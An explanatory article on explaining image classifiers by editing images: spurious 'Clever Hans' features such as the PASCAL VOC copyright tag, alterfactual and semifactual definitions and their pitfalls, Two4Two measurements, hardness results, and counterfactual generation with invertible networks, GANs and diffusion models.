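# Explaining image classifiers by editing relevant and irrelevant features, and finding reliance on spurious ones

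## What editing an image can show about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "horse" or "ankle boot". Most classifiers in use today are neural networks. Such a network computes its answer from millions of numbers set by training on labelled pictures, not from rules someone wrote, and nothing indicates what each number means. A developer can still investigate why the network labelled a picture "ankle boot" by editing the picture and checking whether the output changes. If removing the boot's shaft (the part that rises above the ankle) changes the answer to "sneaker", the shaft mattered. If changing the boot from black to white affects neither the answer nor the score the network gives it, the colour did not matter, at least for that boot.

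### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour image as an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels comes to 1.44 million numbers. A neural network passes them through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from the set before. The last internal layer, known as the penultimate layer, holds a much shorter description of the picture: 2,048 numbers in the network that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for flaws. One linear step then turns those activations into a raw score for each class, the logit. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the $j$-th of the $D$ activations that image $x$ produces in the penultimate layer, the logit of class $k$ is

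$$f_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)+b_k .$$

Each class has its own weight $w_{kj}$ for every activation and its own constant $b_k$. Activation $j$ adds $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, which can be negative, to the logit of class $k$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. In an example from *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". Exponentiation gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly answers "car".

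The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which they tie. For classes $k$ and $l$ that means $f_k(x)=f_l(x)$, or, written out with the formula above,

$$(w_k-w_l)\cdot\phi(x)+b_k-b_l=0 .$$

This boundary is flat in the space of penultimate activations, but it can be folded in complicated ways in pixel space because the earlier layers are not linear. An edit moves the activations, and only the part of that movement along $w_k-w_l$ changes the image's distance from the boundary. Movement at right angles to that direction leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged, however different the edited picture looks to a person.

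### The horse and the copyright tag

A classifier can identify an object correctly while relying on an irrelevant part of the picture. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of the image, pools the descriptions into one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The two performed almost equally well on the class "horse". The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it) of 80.45 per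 cent, and the network had 81.60 per cent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels. For the network, the horse and its rider received the largest shares. For the Fisher vector classifier, the largest share on some pictures fell on the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had such a tag. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the participants noticed the tags for many years.

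When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. The Fisher vector classifier therefore needed the tag to get that picture right. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, this classifier's answer changed to "horse", which shows that the tag could produce that answer even without a horse in the picture.

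This behaviour is called "Clever Hans" after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in early twentieth-century Germany. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintentional changes in his handler's expression and posture. The equivalent in a classifier is a spurious feature, which the classifier uses and which correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. "Shortcut", "confounder" and "Clever Hans feature" mean much the same thing.

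The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on test pictures it did not see in training. That check failed here because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, tags included. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as the usual situation. Validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so accuracy stays high until deployment. For example, if the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, 95 per cent of the waterbirds in both training and test pictures might have water behind them, and 95 per cent of the landbirds might have land. A classifier that used only the background would then score 95 per cent, even though it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

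A classifier may rely on a spurious feature without losing any accuracy on the test set. Neuhaus and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers associated bird feeders with the class "hummingbird" and gave that answer even for a picture of a feeder with no bird on it. If the feeders in a test set always appear with hummingbirds, testing won't expose the mistake. Large pre-trained models have the same weakness. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to text, represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, the best of the models they compared. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, its accuracy fell to 80.5 per cent.

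### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but often not which property of that part mattered. Heatmaps take little effort to make, and they were enough to find the copyright tag, which sat alone in a corner where a person could see at once what it was. But when a heatmap highlights the upper half of a boot, the classifier could be using the presence of the shaft, its width, its colour or its texture. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes this complaint about heatmaps in general, and *CE-FAM* (2025) likewise objects that they leave the user to interpret the highlighted pixels. An edit changes one of those properties and shows how the classifier responds. It can also reveal the effect of properties that have no particular location. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025)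 gives changes of colour and of image quality as examples that heatmap methods may not reach. Editing takes more work, however, because someone has to change the chosen property without changing anything else.

### Relevant to the task, relevant to the model

The tag was irrelevant to the task, but it affected one classifier's output and not the other's. Relevance to the task and relevance to the model are separate properties. A feature is relevant to the task, and is called a core feature, if it makes the label correct. A feature is relevant to the model if changing it changes the classifier's output in a consistent way, whether or not it should. Combining these two properties gives four cases.

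| | The classifier uses the feature | The classifier ignores the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature makes the label correct** | Core feature, used: the horse, for the neural network | Core feature, ignored: the fish, for three pre-trained models |
| **The feature does not make the label correct** | Spurious feature: the copyright tag, for the Fisher vector classifier | Incidental feature: the copyright tag, for the neural network |

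The fish example comes from a second test by Kauffmann and colleagues. In pictures of people holding up their catch, CLIP and two other pre-trained models based similarity on the people and were "unresponsive" to the fish. The models can hardly have ignored the fish entirely, though, because classifiers built on them still told 16 kinds of fish apart with more than 80 per cent accuracy, which would be very difficult from the anglers alone. But when the researchers kept only the pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell for two of the three, from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent in the worse case. Neglect of a core feature is easy to overlook, because there is no odd object in the picture to notice. It also often accompanies reliance on a spurious feature, since a classifier that makes little use of the fish has to base its answer on something else.

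Editing an image can show whether a classifier relies on a feature (the table's columns), but not whether that feature is relevant or spurious (its rows). That depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point with the waterbirds. The water behind the birds is irrelevant if the aim is to classify them by their bodies. With the same pictures and the same classifier, the water would become the core feature if the aim were to classify the birds by habitat, and their own features would be spurious.

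Published definitions of "spurious" differ. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls an attribute spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, whether or not a classifier uses it. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature spurious only if a classifier has learned to use it, and merely correlated otherwise. The narrower definition suits the table better, because under the broader one the tag would count as spurious even for a network that does not use it.

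### Four kinds of explanation

Explanations by example come in several kinds, which are simpler to illustrate with a loan application than with a photograph. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that decides who is creditworthy, and an applicant, a woman with little money, who asks why it rejected her.

| Explanation | What it consists of | What the applicant hears |
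|---|---|---|
| Factual | A similar case with the same decision | Another woman with little money did not get the loan either |
| Counterfactual | An edited input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts in another class | With this much more money, you would get the loan |
| Semifactual | An edited input in which a relevant feature has changed, but not enough to change the class | Even with this much more money, you would not get the loan |
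| Alterfactual | An edited input, changed as much as possible in irrelevant features only, with the same class and the same distance to the decision boundary | Whatever your gender, the decision would be the same |

On a map of all possible applicants, the counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary and the semifactual just short of it. The alterfactual lies far from the original applicant but no closer to the boundary, because the edit moves the applicant parallel to it.

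*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposed a newer kind of explanation, the alterfactual, which changes only irrelevant features. The paper's reason was that knowing which features matter to a decision is not the same as knowing which don't. In its example, an auditor wants to know whether a credit system is fair. The system's counterfactual is "if your income were higher, you would be creditworthy". That may be true even if the applicant's skin colour also counted against them. An alterfactual would address skin colour directly: "whatever your skin colour, the decision would not change".

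The argument is sound, but it needs the clause about distance to the boundary, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system takes an applicant's income in thousands, subtracts 10 if the applicant has dark skin, and grants the loan at a score of 40 or more. A dark-skinned applicant who earns 35,000 scores 25. The counterfactual "with 50,000 you would get the loan" is correct, but it doesn't reveal that a light-skinned applicant would need only 40,000. If only the skin colour is changed, the score rises to 35, which is still a refusal. The statement "whatever your skin colour, the decision would not change" is therefore also correct, even though the system discriminates. The discrimination shows in the distance to the threshold, which shrinks from 15 to 5. By the definitions in the table, this edit is a semifactual, because it changes a relevant feature but not by enough to change the decision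 for this applicant. The edit is evidence that skin colour plays no part only if the distance stays the same, and even then only for that applicant. A system that applied the penalty only to people under thirty would pass the same test for every older applicant, so Mertes and colleagues go too far when they write that such an explanation "ascertains" that the system is fair.

The same reasoning applies to images, though the features here are less sensitive. In a 2024 study, Mertes and colleagues produced both kinds of edit for a classifier that separates ankle boots from sneakers. The counterfactuals added or removed the shaft of the boot. The alterfactuals changed the colour of the shoe or the width of the shaft without changing the predicted class. A developer who saw only the counterfactuals would learn that the shaft affects the classification but would not know whether the colour does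 too.

Features are harder to edit in a photograph than in a loan application, where income is a separate entry. Changing the shaft means changing hundreds of pixels together, usually with a second neural network that generates the new picture and may alter something else as well. There is also no ground truth for which features are irrelevant to the classifier. Mertes and colleagues chose the features they treated as irrelevant based on their experience with the classifier and on two methods that score how much each part of the input contributed, and they concede that they have no definitive proof that the choice was right.

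## Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant to the model

To show that colour plays no part in how a classifier recognises boots, a developer first needs a definition of "no part" that someone can check. Mertes and colleagues proposed one in 2022 and used it again in their study of boots and sneakers. In their terms a feature is irrelevant if it "does not contribute in any way" to the decision, whatever value it takes. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, $x$ the original, $M(x)$ the class the model gives it, $B$ the decision boundary and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. An alterfactual of $x$ is the input $a$ that solves

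$$\max_{a\in X}\; d(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,B)=d(a,B)\ \text{ and }\ M(x)=M(a).$$

Here $d(x,B)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the boundary. The maximisation helps the viewer because if a boot went only from black to dark grey and the answer stayed the same, a change to white might still have changed the answer. The condition on distance excludes edits like the change of skin colour in the loan example. The condition on class is necessary because distance has no sign, so an input just as far from the boundary on the other side would otherwise qualify too.

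The definition does not specify how to measure $d(x,a)$, and the choice largely determines what the edited image looks like. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) built a search that changes an image as much as possible by a chosen measure while keeping the activation of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its original value. When they measured the change in pixels, the search mostly altered brightness and contrast. When they measured it in the activations of a middle layer, the search altered texture, and with a late layer it altered pose. A developer who tries only one measure will therefore miss irrelevant features that another would reveal.

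### How much has to stay the same

The two conditions are one way to define "no effect on the classifier", and other definitions are looser or stricter. For a two-class classifier, let $f$ be the difference between the two logits, so that the sign of $f$ gives the class, and let $\phi$ be the activations of the penultimate layer.

| Test | Condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | $f(a)$ and $f(x)$ have the same sign | Accepts edits that bring the image to the brink of the other class |
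| Same logit difference | $f(a)=f(x)$ | Accepts relevant changes that cancel out |
| Same boundary distance | $d(a,B)=d(x,B)$, same class | Also accepts cancelling changes, and is hard to compute |
| Same activations | $\phi(a)=\phi(x)$ | Rejects changes that the final linear step ignores |

Identical activations imply an identical logit difference, which in turn implies the same class. Neither implication runs the other way.

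Large changes to an image can pass even a fairly tight test. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that takes one picture and an arbitrary second picture, and finds an image that looks almost identical to the second but that the network still assigns to the class of the first, with the same confidence. Simply maximising the change could therefore turn a photograph of a boot into one of a dog, with imperceptible adjustments that keep the network's answer at "ankle boot". That edit would not be evidence that the shaft of the boot doesn't matter. A usable method also has to keep the edited image a plausible member of its class.

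Exact equality is rarely attainable, so a test needs a tolerance, and the scale on which it is measured matters. *NoMatterXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024), which generates alterfactuals for text classifiers, lets the predicted probability shift by up to 0.05. A fixed tolerance in probability allows a larger change in the logit difference when the prediction is confident. In a two-class model, moving from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the logit difference by 0.20, while moving from 0.99 to 0.94 changes it by 1.84, about nine times as much.

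Logits avoid that compression, but checking a single logit is not enough when there are many classes, because another class's logit can overtake it while it stays constant. It is also hard to keep a logit constant. When Tausani and colleagues tested a network trained to resist adversarial changes, the activation of the chosen output unit fell by 34 per cent on average. They call this drop minor, but a loss of a third is far from no effect, even though some drop was likely because they had synthesised the starting images to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

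Nobody can directly calculate boundary distance for a deep network, so Mertes and colleagues use a proxy. They train a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is easy to calculate, to predict the network's decisions from its penultimate activations, and they measure the distance to that boundary. In the space of penultimate activations, the distance to the network's own boundary is $|f|/\lVert w\rVert$, where $f$ is the logit difference and $w$ is the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes. Holding distance and class fixed in that space therefore means holding the logit difference fixed.

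A feature can change a classifier's score without changing the input's distance to the decision boundary, measured in input space. Suppose a classifier computes $f=x_1(1+x_2)$ from two features between 0 and 1, so that its boundary lies at $x_1=0$. For an input with $x_1=0.4$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 doubles the score from 0.4 to 0.8, but the distance to the boundary remains 0.4. A test based on input distance would therefore treat $x_2$ as irrelevant, even though it affects the classifier's confidence while never deciding the class.

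Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the strictest condition, identical activations. They adjusted random noise step by step until its activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural photograph. The result is a metamer of the photograph. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a match in one layer carries over to all later layers and to the decision. People sorting metamers into 16 categories did worse the later the matched layer was. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports that metamers fitted to several networks at once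 can look natural.

A metamer, such as a patch of noise that a network treats the same as a boot, shows that the network discards a lot of information. But it is a poor guide to which *features* the network ignores, because the difference between the noise and the boot is not a nameable feature such as colour or width.

### When two relevant changes cancel

Even an exact match of boundary distance can mislead. Take an invented classifier with three features, each between 0 and 1, and the score

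$$f(x)=3x_1+3x_2+0\cdot x_3-3 .$$

In this example, $x_1$ is the height of a boot's shaft, $x_2$ is the height of its heel and $x_3$ is its brightness. The classifier labels the boot "ankle boot" when the score is positive. It gives equal weight to shaft and heel height and no weight to brightness. A boot at $x=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0.1)$ scores $2.4+1.8-3=1.2$, and its distance to the boundary is $1.2/\sqrt{18}=0.283$.

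| | Shaft, heel, brightness | Score | Distance to boundary | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.283 | 0 |
| Brightness changed | (0.8, 0.6, 1.0) | 1.2 | 0.283 | 0.90 |
| All three changed | (0.4, 1.0, 1.0) | 1.2 | 0.283 | 1.06 |

An alterfactual should change only the brightness here. But also lowering the shaft by 0.4 and raising the heel by 0.4 leaves the score unchanged and takes the edit further from the original. The definition selects this combined edit because it goes further than any other that meets both conditions. A viewer would see a shorter shaft, a higher heel and a brighter boot, and would conclude that none of the three matters, even though the classifier uses only the shaft and heel.

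Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that no relevant feature changed, although they say it was a good indicator in their experiments. That claim is hard to verify without ground truth about which features their classifier used.

Changing one feature at a time reveals the cancellation. If only the shaft drops to 0.4, the score falls from 1.2 to 0, which puts the boot on the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues include a similar check in their method for text. They first delete each word by itself and rank the words by how far the predicted probability falls. Then they replace words with opposites of the same kind, such as "Democrats" for "Republicans", beginning with the least important. After each replacement, they keep the new word only if the probability is still within 0.05 of its original value. A kept replacement can therefore move the probability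 by at most 0.10, so the check rules out large changes that cancel, but not small ones.

### Features that matter only sometimes

Testing features one at a time can also miss a relevant feature, because a feature may matter only when other features take certain values. Mertes and colleagues included such a case in their 2022 user study, in which an imaginary AI judges whether historical documents are forged. The AI receives a document's word count (1 to 500), parchment colour and year of creation (200 BC to AD 200), and it follows fixed rules.

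| Word count | Light parchment | Medium parchment | Dark parchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Forged | Forged | Forged |
| 51–150 | Forged | Forged | Authentic |
| 151–500 | Authentic | Authentic | Authentic |

The year never matters, and the parchment colour matters only for documents of 51 to 150 words. An auditor who tried all three colours on a 300-word document would find no effect. An auditor who changed the parchment of a 100-word document from light to medium would also find none. To discover that colour matters, the auditor has to change the parchment to or from dark on a document of 51 to 150 words.

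The condition on distance helps somewhat. A 300-word document on light parchment would have to lose 150 words before the AI classified it as forged, and the same document on dark parchment would have to lose 250. The distance to the boundary, counted in words, therefore changes with the parchment even where the verdict doesn't. This means the parchment passes a same-class test but fails the alterfactual one, while the year passes both.

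Researchers studying semifactuals have addressed the same problem in two ways. One requirement for a good semifactual in *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) is that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other variables. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) treat such interactions as normal and propose telling the user about them.

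In an example from Aryal and Keane's later paper, a man with a credit score of 550 asks for a loan of \$20,000 and gets it. He would also have got \$65,000, but not \$70,000. As the amount rises, it contributes less to his acceptance, and his unchanged credit score contributes more. Aryal and Keane found this pattern in 89 per cent of some 10,000 semifactuals, the best that eight existing methods had produced on seven datasets. The data were tables rather than photographs, but the warning applies to images as well. A copyright tag might not affect a classifier's decision on a clear picture of a horse, yet change its decision on a blurred one.

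### Measuring irrelevance with Two4Two

Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant therefore requires many images and a way to change one feature while everything else stays fixed. This is possible with computer-generated pictures but not with photographs. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) introduced Two4Two, a generator for user studies that draws two kinds of abstract animal. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other pair sits further in on a "Peeky" than on a "Stretchy".

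A number between 0 and 1 sets the position of the movable legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs do not settle the matter. Sixt and colleagues left this overlap in deliberately, to give a classifier a reason to use other clues, and they planted two:

- **Colour.** In the overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Away from it, the colours gradually even out.
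- **Block shape.** Animals that are clearly Peekies mostly have cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies mostly have round ones. In the overlap the shapes are evenly mixed, so shape tells the classifier nothing that the legs do not.

Background colour, posture and position in the picture vary independently of the class. On these pictures the researchers trained an invertible neural network (a network that can also run backwards, from activations to image), which reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on test pictures. They then generated pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and compared the network's outputs in three ways. The flip percentage is the share of pairs in which the predicted class differs. The median logit change is the typical size of the shift in the score, whatever its direction. For the third measure, they fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit, $\Delta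 f_i$, from the change in the attribute. If $\widehat{\Delta f_i}$ is the line's prediction for pair $i$ and $\overline{\Delta f}$ the average change, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(\Delta f_i-\widehat{\Delta f_i}\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(\Delta f_i-\overline{\Delta f}\big)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the change in the attribute fully accounts for the change in the logit, and an $R^2$ of 0 means the line explains none of the variation in the logit change.

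| Attribute | Predictions flipped (%) | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.68 | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.08 | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92 | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64 | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 3.48 | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.64 | 0.523 | 0.006 |

By the first two measures, none of the features here is irrelevant. Changing the background flips about one prediction in 38, nearly as many as changing the block shape does. Bending and rotation shift the logit more than block shape does, even though they are unrelated to the class. If a feature had to contribute nothing in any way to count as irrelevant, this network would have no irrelevant features.

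Only $R^2$ distinguishes the three attributes with no link to the class from the others. Making the blocks rounder tends to push the score one way, while changing the background raises it on some pictures and lowers it on others, with no linear trend. A workable definition of relevance therefore has to require a *consistent* effect, and one flipped prediction is weak evidence that a classifier uses a feature. In terms of the four cases introduced earlier, the legs are a core feature, colour and block shape are spurious features of unequal strength, and the background is incidental.

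The researchers also measured the network's internal activations. Changing the background moved them by 60.3 units on average, more than changing the animal's colour did (53.8). But the movement due to background was almost at a right angle to the classifier's weight vector, averaging 89.7 degrees, compared with 85.3 for colour and 79.9 for the legs. A test that required identical activations would have wrongly ranked the background as more relevant than the colour.

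Because $R^2$ measures the fit of a straight line, it can also miss a feature that raises the score at both ends of its range, or one that works in opposite directions on two groups of images. Rotation about the vertical axis covers a full circle, so its lowest and highest values give the same view of the animal, and a straight line is a poor model of its effect. Its $R^2$ of 0.001 is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance than the 0.006 for background colour. Plotting the change in the logit against the change in the attribute, separately for different kinds of picture, would reveal patterns that $R^2$ misses.

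### Competing definitions of "even if"

Semifactuals also leave the class unchanged, and their definitions offer other ways to express that something does not matter. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, find that no single formalisation has general acceptance. A hiring example from Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Even-if Explanations*, shows how far apart the candidates are. A company's model looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant wants part-time work, whether the salary request is below \$5,000 a month, and whether the job is on site. Its score is

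$$f=-2\cdot\text{part-time}+2\cdot\text{low salary}+0\cdot\text{on-site}+1,$$

and it accepts anyone who scores 0 or more. Only people who want part-time work at a high salary are turned away. Consider an applicant who wants full-time work on site at a low salary, and so scores 3.

| Definition | What to look for | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change | The most features changed with the same class | Remote work and a high salary, or remote work and part-time hours |
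| Sparse change | One feature changed as far as possible, the others kept close | Part-time hours, for example |
| Minimal sufficient reason | The fewest features that guarantee the class, whatever the others are | Full-time hours alone, or a low salary alone |
| Alterfactual | The most change with the same class and the same score | Remote work |

Alfano and colleagues use the maximum-change definition. Both of its answers change the place of work, the one feature with zero weight, along with a feature whose change lowers the score from 3 to 1. Aryal and Keane adopt the sparse definition, which also permits a change to a relevant feature. Only the alterfactual changes the place of work alone.

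Minimal sufficient reasons support the strongest claim because they cover every combination of the remaining features rather than one edited example. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for $x$ if $M(x_S;z_{\bar S})=M(x)$ for every possible input $z$, where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from $z$. There are two minimal sufficient reasons for this applicant's result. One fixes the full-time hours and lets the salary vary, while the other fixes the low salary and lets the hours vary. So the claim "no matter what the salary is" holds for this applicant only if the hours stay fixed.

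### How hard it is to find these edits

Finding the best edit under these definitions is computationally hard for neural networks. Alfano and colleagues proved that the maximum-change problem is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An efficient algorithm does exist for a single linear step, like the hiring model. According to the survey by Artelt and colleagues, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is even harder.

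Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that the sufficient reason it finds for a single input is within any bounded factor of the smallest possible size. For counterfactuals with yes-or-no inputs, Artelt and colleagues rule out even an exponentially loose guarantee, and their result holds for networks with just one hidden layer.

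The situation improves when the question concerns a whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues score a set of features $S$ by how well it fixes the class on average:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\Pr_{z}\big(M(z)=M(x)\,\big|\,z_S=x_S\big)\Big].$$

That is, $v$ is the probability that a random input $x$ and another random input $z$ that agrees with it on $S$ receive the same class. They prove that $v$ never falls when $S$ gains a feature, though the probability for a single input $x$ can fall. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant in the hiring model are equally common, and consider one whom the model accepts although she wants part-time work. The model accepts 75 per cent of all applicants but only 50 per cent of part-time applicants, so fixing her hours makes her outcome less certain. Averaged over all applicants, fixing the hours raises $v$ from 0.625 to 0.75, and fixing the salary as well raises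 it to 1.

Because the average never falls, a simple procedure can start with all the features, repeatedly drop the one whose removal lowers $v$ least, and stop when any further removal would take $v$ below a chosen target. With a target of 1, it correctly drops only the place of work from the hiring model. If a model runs in polynomial time, as neural networks do, so does the procedure on a fixed dataset. Removing any feature from the set it returns would take $v$ below the target, but a different set might be smaller. A target of 1 keeps every feature that ever affects the class, which would be nearly all of them in a network like the one trained on Two4Two, where even the background flips some predictions. A lower target allows occasional flips, but several different sets may then meet it.

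These hardness results concern the worst case, and most of them assume discrete features. Artelt and colleagues note that continuous features, which is how image-editing methods usually treat pixels, remain largely unexplored. The results do not rule out finding good edits, and Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a reasonable explanation rather than the best one. But an edit described as changing an image "as much as possible" is in practice the largest change that a particular search found. A developer with a short list of named attributes can have a computer try every subset, since ten attributes have only 1,024, but this is not possible for the 1.44 million numbers of a photograph.

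## Making edits that change the decision

To find a counterfactual for an image $x$, let $f$ again be the difference between the two logits, arranged so that $f(x)$ is positive. Let $d$ measure how far an edited image $\tilde x$ is from the original, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the data manifold, the set of images that look like real data. Bender and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\ \text{ and }\ \tilde x\in\mathcal{M}.$$

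The condition on $f$ ensures that the edit flips the decision. Minimising $d$ removes differences that are not needed to flip it, so a viewer can take the remaining ones as the features that mattered. Both $f$ and $d$ are easy to compute, but nobody has a formula for $\mathcal{M}$, so most of the methods below use an image generator in its place.

### Why descent on pixels fails

Without the condition on $\mathcal{M}$, the obvious approach is gradient descent: compute how $f$ responds to each number in the image, shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers $f$, and repeat. Suppose that in the earlier picture of 800 by 600 pixels, which has 1.44 million numbers, changing any one number by one level out of 255 moves $f$ by only 0.00001. Shifting every number by one level in the direction that lowers $f$ then lowers it by 14.4, whereas the logits for "car" and "cat" in the earlier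 softmax example were only 1.9 apart. This is an adversarial change, which flips the decision but leaves the picture looking the same, because nobody can see a difference of one level.

Minimising $d$ makes the problem worse, because invisible noise is a very small change. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce counterfactuals. When they penalised the pixel distance between the counterfactual and the original, the generator began to add imperceptible noise to the original.

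Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes are less vulnerable. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie explain in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) that the same descent produces visible, meaningful changes when applied to them. But such training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it produces a different classifier from the one the developer wanted to explain. DVCE tries to avoid these problems by keeping the original classifier and using a robust classifier's gradient to guide the edit. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), DVCE compares the gradients of the two classifiers and, if the angle between them is too large, projects the original classifier's gradient onto a cone around the robust one's. When the gradients differ a lot, the robust classifier largely determines the edit, which may then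 explain that classifier instead of the original.

### Running the classifier backwards

The invertible network that Sixt and colleagues trained on their abstract animals needs no separate generator. It computes activations $z=\varphi(x)$ and then the logit $f(x)=w^{T}z+b$, and its inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ turns activations back into an image. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the weight vector to the activations gives

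$$w^{T}(z+\alpha w)+b=f(x)+\alpha\,w^{T}w .$$

The choice of $\alpha$ therefore sets the change in the logit exactly. If the logit is 5 and $w^{T}w$ is 25, then $\alpha=-0.2$ puts the image on the decision boundary and $\alpha=-0.4$ gives a logit of −5. The counterfactual is $\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$. Computing it for a series of $\alpha$ values gives a row of images in which a Peeky gradually becomes a Stretchy.

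This edit requires no search and follows the shortest path to the decision boundary in activation space. The same network classifies and generates the images, so no second model can introduce other changes. But most classifiers discard information on the way to the penultimate layer, as the metamers showed, so they have no inverse and the method can't be used on them. Even with an inverse, $z+\alpha w$ may not correspond to a realistic image. A step along $w$ also changes every feature that contributes to the logit at once. The legs, the colour and the shape of the blocks may all change together, and the viewer has to work out which of them the network was using.

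### From GANs to diffusion models

A classifier with no inverse needs a separate generator. Earlier work often used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Such a generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets out the general recipe, which works with other kinds of generator too. An encoder finds a code from which $G$ approximately reproduces the original image, and gradient descent then changes the code instead of the pixels:

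$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every candidate is now a picture that $G$ can draw, which excludes most invisible noise. But the reproduction is only approximate. A boot may come back with different stitching before the search has taken a single step, and the viewer cannot tell this difference from one that the classifier caused.

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for this purpose. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the image at noise level $t$ is

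$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The model reverses this in many small steps, each producing a slightly cleaner image. To edit a picture, a method can add a moderate amount of noise, enough to blur the details but not the layout, and steer the details towards another class during the denoising.

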